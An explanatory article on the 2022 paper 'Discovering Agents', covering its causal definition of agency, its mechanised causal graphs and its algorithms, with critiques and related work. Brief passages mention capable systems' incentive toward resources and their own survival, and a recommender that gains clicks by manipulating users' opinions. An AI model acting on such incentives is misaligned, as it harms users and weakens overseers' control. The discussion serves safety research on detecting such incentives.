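# Discovering Agents: a causal definition of agency and a procedure for finding agents by experiment

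## What does the paper count as an agent, and why does it need a definition?

In economics and artificial intelligence research, an agent is something that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. Textbooks usually say who the agents are (the firm, the consumer, the player), but in real systems they have to be identified. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. It also gives algorithms that turn experimental results into a diagram of who decides what, and for which goal. The six authors, four of them at the AI company DeepMind, released the paper in August 2022, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it the following year. They support the proposal with mathematical proofs and examples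 worked out by hand, but did not run the algorithms on a real system.

The motive for defining agents was safety. A system that competently pursues a goal may behave badly in conditions its designers never anticipated, and almost any goal gives a capable system some use for resources and for its own survival. Researchers who want to spot these problems before training a system draw causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what the system decides, what it knows when it decides, and what counts as success. A researcher can use a correct diagram to work out which parts of the world the system would benefit from influencing. But Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, their summary for DeepMind's website, asked how anyone knows that a diagram accurately models a training set-up. Often nobody knew, because modellers labelled one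 variable as the decision and another as the goal without much justification, and any mistake in the labels carried over into the safety conclusion.

### Causal models and a mouse on ice

The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is more often in one outer square than in the other. The variable D is the mouse's choice, X is its new position, and U records whether it gets the cheese.

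A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from random noise, which represents everything the model leaves out. For the mouse, X depends on D and on random effects of the ice, and U depends on X and on where the cheese is. The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the second variable's equation takes the first as an input, so the mouse's graph is D → X → U. There is no arrow from D to U because the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only by affecting where it ends up.

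Equations of this kind can be used to work out the effects of an intervention, which correlations alone cannot. An intervention, written do(X = right), replaces the equation for X with a constant, as if somebody had picked up the mouse and set it down on the right. This changes the chance of cheese, because the equation for U still takes X as an input, but it doesn't change the mouse's choice D, because effects don't travel backwards along the arrows. Seeing the mouse end up on the right without intervening, by contrast, is evidence about what it chose. A soft intervention replaces an equation with another equation instead of a constant. For example, if someone scatters sand on the ice, the mouse's position still depends on its choice, but follows it more reliably.

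An influence diagram keeps the graph but leaves the decisions without equations. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (the things the decision-maker wants more of) and circles for chance events. For each decision, the diagram specifies only what the decision-maker can observe at the time. The decision-maker supplies a decision rule, which maps those observations to an action and may include randomness. A policy is the collection of decision rules for all of one agent's decisions. Using the policy to fill in the missing equations turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal model, from which one can compute the agent's expected utility, the sum of each possible utility multiplied by its probability. A lone rational agent picks the policy that maximizes this sum. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is "left", "right" or some mixture of the two.

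When an intervention happens turns out to matter as much as what it changes. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the other side for good, and the mouse gets many trials in which to find out. It will start going the other way. If the experimenter swaps the cheese only once, in a single trial after the mouse has settled into its habits, the mouse goes the old way and misses. Researchers call the permanent change a pre-policy intervention and the one-off swap a post-policy intervention. The definition of an agent concerns pre-policy interventions, since a decision-maker that has no chance to respond cannot show whether it would. (In the formal version, each equation gets a "mechanism variable" of its own that an experimenter can set.)

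### Moved by reasons

The definition starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that reasons move an agent's outputs. Kenton and colleagues say the reason for an action is that the agent "expects" it to bring about an outcome the agent finds desirable. They put "expects" in scare quotes, and the definition doesn't require a system to have thoughts. But if such an expectation explains the action, then a different expectation would have produced a different action. This turns a claim about reasons, which are hard to observe, into a claim about what would happen in an experiment.

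Discovering Agents contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, so if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew this, it would probably set a different one. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is also optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Unlike the firm's price, the rock's size is not explained by what it achieves.

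The firm in that example has to know that its customers' tastes have changed. If it never hears about the change, it will keep its old price, but that doesn't mean it isn't an agent. So a failure to adapt counts against agency only if the system had some way to find out about the change. We can simply tell people, but a mouse needs repeated trials to learn. With an ant or a neural network, it isn't always clear what would count as telling it, and many of the hard cases arise from this.

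### How it differs from other definitions

Under Dennett's test, the intentional stance, something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an elaboration of this test or an alternative to it, depending on how one reads Dennett. In practice, their definition identifies agents by experiment rather than by usefulness to an observer.

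Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback, seems even closer to the causal definition, because it describes an agent's behaviour as something that "adapts to achieve an objective". The difference is that the causal definition requires the rule behind the behaviour to adapt. A thermostat fits the cybernetic wording because its output changes with the temperature, but its rule for turning temperature into output never changes. The causal definition shares with decision theory and economics the idea that agents select policies to optimise objectives, but it doesn't require anyone to specify the decision-maker or the objective in advance.

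In 2020, Alex Flint proposed starting with the whole system, which he defined as any part of the world that predictably moves towards one of a few target states. This doesn't settle which part of the system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Flint also suggested redirectability, roughly the idea that changing the agent sends the whole system towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues could not see how to use this to find decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes where the system ends up. For example, putting sand on the ice changes how often the mouse gets its cheese, but the ice is not an agent.

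The closest rival is the formal account in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description lists what the system does in response to each input. In an "agent" description, the system has a particular goal and mostly takes the best action for it, with occasional errors. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. If agent and device are considered equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule makes the probability of an agent A / (A + B), where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions and B is the same average for devices. The idea is close to data compression, since a description that predicts the behaviour well is also a short way to record it.

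They tested this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test strongly favoured the device description. When it went directly to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent description at odds of more than 900 to 1. The test also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all is evidence of an agent.

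Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the method fails in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, because a description of the behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. Applying Orseau and colleagues' own formulas to the mouse confirms this. Suppose the two candidate goals are being on the left and being on the right, and the mouse goes right T times in a row. The device model initially assigns equal probability to every rate at which the mouse might go right, which gives that run a probability of 1/(T + 1). The agent model initially assigns equal probability to every rate at which the mouse might err, which gives the same result. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 50 per cent, however many trials there are.

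The problem goes away, however, once the situation varies. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese before it moves, the cheese is on each side in 50 of 100 trials, and the mouse walks to it every time. The device model now has to learn two separate habits, so it assigns the behaviour a probability of 1/51 × 1/51. The agent model, with "reach the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" as the candidate goals, assigns it 1/101. The odds are then about 26 to 1 in favour of an agent, even though the mouse still has only two actions available. So the objection holds for the mouse as the paper describes it, which observes nothing, but the cause is more the unchanging situation than the small number of actions.

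Discovering Agents also objects that compression considers only what a system does, not what it would do, so it may count an accidentally optimal system as an agent. The rock in the pipe is a weak example of this, because a rock that sits still has a very short mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues themselves use a falling stone as an example of something that is easier to predict with physics than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. The objection does hold for their maze simulation, where the experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves. A triangle on a fixed script that leads straight to the magenta balloon scores as an agent, but if someone moved the balloon, the script would take the triangle to an empty square.

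Orseau and colleagues could answer that they never meant to settle what the triangle really is, since their probability is subjective by design and depends on what the observer knows. The two definitions also give different results for a more important case in *Agents and Devices*, the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Without search, the network just maps board positions to moves. Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. By the causal definition, the trained network on its own is not an agent, because it would play the same moves if the rules of Go changed.

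*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a later line of work on "as-if" agency, treats the intentional stance as optional, allows many different readings of the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. Experiments give Kenton and colleagues more to go on than a record of past behaviour, but the borderline cases show that experiments still leave some choice in how to describe a system.

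### Thermostats and frozen policies

People have disagreed for decades about whether thermostats are agents. Some authors count thermostats and even guided torpedoes as agents, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recounts, while others insist that such things only behave as if they were. For Kenton and colleagues, the answer depends on what one includes in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt to the change, so it is not an agent. But its designers would likely have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent.

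The same reasoning covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. After training, engineers usually freeze the policy. If the effects of its actions then change, the frozen policy behaves as before, so it is generally not an agent. Retraining in the changed environment produces a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

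Suppose a plumber chose the rock for the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger rock, so the rock and plumber together adapt, while an identical rock that the current washed in does not. This distinction seems right, but it means that nobody can tell whether a rock is part of an agent by examining the rock, and that almost any manufactured object belongs to some agent if we trace its history back far enough.

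Ryan Carey, a co-author of earlier work on incentives in influence diagrams, questioned this in a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) forum post, also titled *Discovering Agents*. Carey wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape it count as representations of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant goes into battle because something inside it represents a wish to protect the queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming fight must be. Carey doubted that such questions have right or wrong answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard agents are to identify than to make identifying them practical.

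Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex comes from a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and Everitt said the same of the ant. Everitt then suggested a category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. An ant probably would not quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed, and the reply leaves Carey's question about the accuracy of beliefs mostly unanswered. But the distinction matters to anyone worried about what a deployed AI system might do, because it separates systems that can adapt by themselves from systems that adapt only when a laboratory trains them.

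### Adaptation inside the context

Language models make it hard to say whether a system with fixed weights is an agent. Consider a policy that was trained with the cheese always on the left and cannot see the grid. It will always go left, and is clearly not an agent by itself. Now suppose the policy can see the grid and has learned to walk towards the cheese wherever it is. Its behaviour then changes when the cheese is moved. In a third case, a language model controls a body in a simulated world, and gravity is weakened. The model detects that its jumps overshoot, reasons about why, and changes how it moves. Its weights haven't changed, yet it looks very much like a system adapting to a change in what its actions do.

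Whether it counts depends on what one calls the policy. If the policy is the complete function that the network computes, from everything in its context to its next output, then that function is fixed and nothing has adapted. If the policy is the way of moving that the model settled on after a few bad jumps, then the policy changed, and the model's reasoning in context is what changed it. The definition does not choose between these descriptions. (The wider complaint, that the modeller's split between variables and the rules behind them is arbitrary, concerns the formal method as a whole.)

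It seems more consistent to count the language model as an agent. One could also describe a person as a fixed function from an entire life's experience to the next action, and on that description no person ever adapts. Kenton and colleagues instead count humans as agents because humans change their behaviour when suitably informed, and being informed is just another observation. A model that responds to the same news in the same way arguably counts too. The sighted cheese-seeker is harder to classify. It copes when the cheese moves, but if the effects of its "left" and "right" commands are swapped, it will move away from the cheese every time. A yes-or-no definition has no good way to record that it adapts to some changes and not to others.

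Several of the same researchers moved in this direction in 2023 with *Agency from a causal perspective*. Writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues took agency to mean goal-directedness and broke it into parts that come in degrees. An agent needs some freedom to choose how it acts, and its actions need to have consequences. The most important part is still adaptation. Their example is Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If the grass were replaced with a kind that needs less water, he would likely water it less.

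MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's hierarchy of ways to adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species that grows warmer fur over many generations and a person who puts on a coat are both responding to cold, but at very different speeds. The reflex and the ant's readiness to fight, as Everitt described them, would be Darwinian. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that language models are probably Gregorian, since people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from humans during training. The account therefore needs no special exception for models that learn in context.

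The group also sketched ways to measure adaptation. Speed is how soon a system responds to a change, and effectiveness is how well it performs with the change compared with without it. Robustness depends on which changes in the environment the system can handle, and retargetability on which changes of goal. The blind policy would score zero for robustness and the sighted one a little higher. Other dimensions include how coherently a system pursues one goal over time and whether it tries to preserve itself. AlphaGo, for example, can be more coherent than humans while having far less freedom of action. All this remained a research programme, with no measurements of any actual system. In the post, the group also promised a proof that an agent needs a causal model of its world to adapt. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents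 able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment learn such models.

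## How does the procedure find agents from interventions?

To apply the definition, an experimenter needs to change some of the rules behind a system's behaviour and see how the others respond. Kenton and colleagues therefore split the variables of a causal model into two groups. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single run, such as the mouse's choice D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. Each one has its own mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. For the mouse, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, Ũ is how often the cheese is on each side, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. A model divided this way is called a mechanised structural causal model, and its graph is called a mechanised causal graph.

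The object-level part of the mouse's graph is still D → X → U, and each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. There are also arrows from X̃ to D̃ and from Ũ to D̃, because the mouse's rule depends on the ice and on the cheese. These arrows can point backwards, even though the mouse chooses before it slips, because it learns about the ice from earlier trials.

An appendix to the paper derives arrows of this kind for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule in round two depends on what it picked and earned in round one. If the modeller leaves the events of round one out of the graph, the graph has a direct arrow from the mechanism behind the reward to the program's rule. The modeller then merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, intervening on a merged mechanism by changing it in both rounds, so that the program can learn,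 and measuring it by looking at round two.

In this model, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, such as by sanding the ice for every trial, and a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable, such as by moving the mouse in one later run. To measure how the mouse's rule responds to a changed mechanism, the experimenter waits until the mouse has formed new habits, then estimates the rule from many runs (strictly, infinitely many).

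The construction is a variant of the mechanised games that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed at about the same time in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to offer the worker a job. Suppose an intervention on a mechanism makes a lottery pick who goes to university, and the firm knows this before it sets its hiring rule. A degree is then no longer a sign of diligence, and the firm does best to hire everyone. If someone instead sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring rule doesn't change. Hammond and colleagues label the decisions and utilities in advance, whereas Kenton and colleagues remove these labels and try to recover them by experiment.

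### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 builds a mechanised causal graph from interventional data (measurements of how variables are distributed after each intervention). To test whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, switches W between two values and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one choice of the fixed values, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. It repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, 30 in the mouse example.

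Fixing everything else rules out indirect effects, such as the effect of D on U through the mouse's position. The proof that this procedure finds the correct arrows takes one line, because an arrow in a causal model means a direct effect with everything else fixed.

Finding the arrows into D̃ requires calculating the mouse's probability of reaching the cheese for each choice. The paper sets p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, to 0.75, and q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, to 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can reach the cheese by ending up on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

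| Situation | p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Position makes no difference to cheese | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Choice makes no difference to position | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |

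With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃. With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 causes the same switch, so the algorithm also draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

Only some changes to a mechanism would reveal these arrows. Choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice switches only when p or q crosses 0.5. If an experimenter made the ice less slippery, raising p from 0.75 to 0.95, the mouse would keep going right and would seem to ignore the ice. Algorithm 1 avoids this mistake because it assumes data from every possible intervention.

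### Terminal edges

The two arrows into D̃ show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but they don't show which of the two it ultimately cares about. For this, Algorithm 1 labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W has no effect on any other variable. This means that W matters for its own sake, whatever it leads to.
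- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V has no effect on any other variable. This means that V was adapting for the sake of its effects. If the response continued, it would have some other cause, such as a physical link between the two mechanisms.

To remove a variable's effects, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects, so that they no longer depend on it. "Discovering Agents" calls this a structural mechanism intervention. The experimenter has to change the mechanisms so that an agent, if there is one, can find out about the change.

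The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets both conditions. U has no effects in this model, so there is nothing to remove, and the mouse still switches sides when the cheese moves. To remove the effects of D, the experimenter can make the ice so slippery that p = 0.5. The mouse then gets the cheese half the time whatever it chooses, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule. The same is true if the experimenter always puts the mouse on the right, because its choice again makes no difference.

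The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is not terminal, because the mouse's position matters only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter removes the effect of the mouse's position by setting q = 0.5, which makes the cheese equally likely on either side. The mouse then has no reason to prefer either side, and changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 no longer affects its rule.

### From arrows to agents, and back

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points into the variable's mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge starts from that mechanism. It labels everything else a chance variable. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, as in the influence diagram a modeller would draw by hand.

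The algorithm then sorts the decisions and utilities into agents. Variables whose mechanisms are connected through terminal edges, in either direction, belong to the same agent and get the same colour. If a second animal in the grid wanted only water, its terminal edges would form their own group, so it would count as a separate agent. The result is a game graph, an influence diagram that can contain several agents. Grouping by goals fails when two agents share a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes a different approach to groups and examines whether their joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed.

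Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction and derives a mechanised causal graph from a game graph. It gives every variable a mechanism, then uses s-reachability, a test Koller and Milch published in 2003, to find which mechanisms a rational decision-maker would respond to. To test whether V's mechanism, Ṽ, matters to decision D, the algorithm adds an imaginary extra cause of V to the graph. It draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃ if learning the extra cause's value could still give us information about the agent's utilities downstream of D when we already know the decision and everything the agent observed when making it. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's own utilities and D can affect V without going through another of those utilities.

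In the mouse's game graph, both X and U pass the test, so Algorithm 3 recovers the arrows found in the experiments. If the mouse could see the cheese before moving, its best rule on reasonably firm ice would be to head for the cheese, however often the cheese was on each side. The mechanism that places the cheese would no longer have an arrow to the mouse's decision rule.

By Theorem 2, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back gives the original game graph if the game satisfies five assumptions (explained below). Theorem 3 covers the round trip that starts from a mechanised graph, under two conditions. The graph must be one that Algorithm 1 could produce from a game satisfying the five assumptions, and any mechanism that responds to another mechanism must have at least one incoming terminal edge. Suppose, for example, that slippery ice also made the cheese slide to the left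 more often. The mechanised graph would have an arrow from X̃ to Ũ, but a game graph cannot represent this arrow, so it would be missing after the round trip.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The main result, Theorem 1, is that if a real situation is a game that satisfies the five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together produce the correct game graph. Kenton and colleagues prove this by constructing an experiment that would reveal any decision-maker.

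Assumption 1 requires that each agent have at least one decision and one utility, and that no two agents share a utility. If each decision is linked to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, these links must also join all of that agent's decisions and utilities into a single group. One agent's decisions may still affect another agent's utilities. The assumption guarantees that every decision can affect at least one of its own agent's utilities, so the experimenter has a path from each decision to a utility. It also ensures that the colours match the agents.

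Assumption 5 is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way. In the proof, the experimenter uses this power to copy the value of D along the path to U and stop everything else from depending on D. In the mouse's case, this means removing the ice and always putting the cheese on the right. The same power also lets the algorithm find out what an agent can observe. The experimenter can impose a decision rule that uses all the available information, and that information then shows up as ordinary arrows into the decision.

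Assumption 2 is that agents always choose the decision rule with the highest expected utility, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms. This applies even to situations that never arise, and it implies that the agents know about the interventions. So the mouse goes right at first, then goes left when the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the left. This shows that D̃ responds to Ũ, as a terminal edge requires.

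Under Assumption 3, agents have a fixed order of preference among decision rules, and when several rules are equally good, they always pick the one that comes first. Without this assumption, the procedure could miss an agent. If p = 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect, so both choices are equally good. The mouse might still go to the side where it finds the cheese more often, which is right when q = 0.9 and left when q = 0.1. Algorithm 1 would then classify the mouse as not responding for the sake of its choice's effects, and would remove the label from the terminal edge between Ũ and D̃. As a result, Algorithm 2 would find no agent. A mouse that always goes right when there is a tie avoids this problem.

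Ties could also make the procedure mistake X for a goal. If the mouse changed sides with the ice when q = 0.5, the arrow from X̃ to D̃ would meet the condition that D̃ still responds to X̃ after X loses its effects. Assumptions 2 and 3 together rule this out. Once the experimenter has cut a non-utility variable off from its effects, its mechanism can't change the agent's expected utility, so an agent that switches only when it has a reason to will not respond.

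Hammond and colleagues handle ties without a preference order. In their models, the other mechanisms determine a set of rational decision rules, and an arrow from one of those mechanisms means that changing it can change the set. When the mouse's choice has no effect, every rule is in the set whatever the value of q, so there is no arrow. A drawback is that a causal question can have several answers. In the university example, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium (a combination of rules in which neither side could do better by changing its own) the worker and the firm reach. This approach would also be hard to use for discovering agents, because an experimenter sees only the rule the mouse adopts and not the others that would have been equally good for it.

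Assumption 4 is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. The proof uses it to show that the algorithms never label anything else a decision. This is very close to assuming the conclusion, since Algorithm 2 identifies decisions by their incoming terminal edges. The other half of the proof, that the algorithms find every decision, is much more substantive. One could defend Assumption 4 as part of what the paper means by an agent, because a variable that adapts for the sake of its effects fits the paper's definition. But on that reading, the theorem gives no independent evidence that whatever passes the test is an agent in any richer sense.

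Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 should find every decision, though it may label other things as decisions too. The model must include the utility or a variable on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make interventions that would change the agent's best policy, and must make them in a way that lets the policy respond. These conditions are much easier to meet than the five assumptions, which require perfect rationality and complete control over every mechanism. But the paper doesn't prove that they are sufficient, and they seem to need some version of the rule about ties. The mouse that drifts towards the cheese when its choice has no effect meets all of them, and the algorithms would still miss it.

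### Independent mechanisms

The arrows between mechanisms conflict with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, a common assumption in causal machine learning, which tries to build knowledge of cause and effect into learning systems. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states that two mechanisms should neither inform nor influence each other. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the principle with altitude and temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical relationship between altitude and temperature is the same everywhere, so a system that has learned it in one country can use it in another.

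The mouse example violates both parts of the principle. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, so one mechanism influences another. We can also learn about the other mechanisms from the rule. If the mouse has settled on going left, then either the cheese is usually on the left or the mouse usually slips, but not both. Hammond and colleagues note that game-theoretic models also violate the principle, because players choose their rules in response to the game and to each other.

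Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to that rule. They expect the problem to arise with sociological data and with data from reinforcement learning systems during training. They also say this limits the principle, and methods based on it, to systems without agents, but their result doesn't support a claim that strong. How slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be are still independent, even though the mouse responds to both, so a method that relied only on those two mechanisms could still work with the mouse present. Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can find the dependent mechanisms in a system, so that researchers know where they can still rely on the principle.

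## What did the method reveal about earlier causal models, and where does it fail?

Kenton and colleagues test their method on a few small systems, which they specify in advance and analyse by reasoning rather than from data. The examples can therefore show that a diagram is wrong or that the algorithms give a wrong answer, but not how often either happens in practice. The simplest example is a chain of three variables with no decision-maker. No mechanism responds to another, so the algorithms correctly find no agents.

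### Recommendations and opinions

The first correction concerns a program that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible from a user. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worried in *Agent Incentives* that such a program might manipulate the user. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict, so the program could gain clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

They called this an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. To test for one, imagine that the program could choose how its posts affect the user's opinion without changing their other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility.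 Here the path is posts → opinion → clicks.

Their remedy was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still change the user's opinion, but there is no longer an arrow from that opinion to the utility, so the program has no incentive to change it.

Kenton and colleagues redrew this system with its mechanisms and found that the answer depends on where the predictions come from. Let H₂ be the user's opinion after seeing the posts, D the choice of posts and U the predicted clicks. If engineers train the predictor on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts changes the training data, which changes the predictor and, in turn, the program's policy. The mechanised graph therefore has a path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, which the original diagram doesn't show.

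For example, suppose new users click on 50 per cent of cooking posts and 40 per cent of angry political ones, but after a week of angry posts they click on 80 per cent of those. A predictor trained mostly on users who have had a week of angry posts will predict more clicks for angry posts, so the program will show them. If angry posts didn't change users' opinions, the same training process would produce a predictor that predicted more clicks for cooking posts. The program's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, even though its utility doesn't include the user's new opinion.

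Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as influencing the human in a goal-directed way. The path alone isn't enough to support that reading, because H̃₂ covers everything that shapes the later opinion, including changes the posts didn't cause. If people lost interest in cooking during the year for reasons unrelated to the posts, the predictor and the policy would also change, but this would not be manipulation.

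Everitt and colleagues had also seen this danger, and warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. They suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Their theorem still holds, because it takes the utility function as given, and a program with a fixed predictor cannot increase its utility by changing the user's mind. But the example does show that two systems with different safety problems can have the same influence diagram.

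Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow from another mechanism. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many cases, since modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent. The assumption is least safe when a system learns its utility function from the behaviour of people who also appear in the diagram, as the recommender does.

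Even a diagram that passes this test can only rule out an incentive to change opinions, and a program may change them without one. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, describes a program that could get the most clicks by showing panda posts, because the first one would change the user's tastes. The redesigned program ignores that effect and shows cat posts instead. But the diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinion, so the cat posts may also change the user's tastes.

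Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, measured this side effect in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. They scored recommendations without counting any benefit from changes in users' preferences. One version did this by treating preferences as if they had stayed where they started, which is how Farquhar and colleagues interpret the earlier redesign. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the remaining influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

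### The actor and the critic

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised another challenge in a private communication in 2019. It concerned actor-critic programs, a common kind of reinforcement learner. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action.

In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic produces Q, a list of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's predicted reward for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

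Christiano pointed out that it seems reasonable to draw this system with the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance event. In that diagram, Q affects W only through Y. The state and the reward are not on that path, so the test from *Agent Incentives* implies that the program has no incentive to influence either. This is wrong, because the program learns to choose actions that lead to reward.

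A small example shows what the diagram leaves out. Suppose the program can push a door or wait. The door ends up open with probability 0.7 after a push and 0.2 after waiting. The program gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.66 for pushing (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 0.26 for waiting, so the actor pushes. If somebody rebuilds the door so that waiting opens it more often than pushing, the critic learns to predict a higher reward for waiting, and the actor learns to wait.

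Algorithm 1 breaks this response into two steps. The critic's rule responds to the mechanism behind the state, so there is an arrow from S̃ to Q̃. The actor's rule responds to the critic's rule, but there is no arrow from S̃ to Ã, because if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor will keep pushing no matter how the door works. The terminal edges, which mark what each decision is ultimately for, run from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃. Algorithm 2 therefore finds two agents, an actor whose objective is a high prediction and a critic whose objective is an accurate one.

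The incentive test applies only to diagrams with one agent, so it can't produce the faulty conclusion from the two-agent diagram. But the two-agent diagram doesn't lead to the right conclusion either, because neither agent has a path to its own utility through the state or the reward. The critic influences the state by shaping the actor's rule during training, which a path in the diagram of a single run can't represent. Kenton and colleagues say a new concept of incentives is needed to capture what the actor and critic do jointly.

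Kenton and colleagues also offer a simpler diagram that leaves out Q, Y and W. It has one agent, which chooses A and whose utility is the reward, and the path A → S → R. Because the state and the reward are now on the path, the test correctly finds an incentive to influence both. They call this coarse-grained diagram an accurate description of the same system, but they don't derive it from the detailed one.

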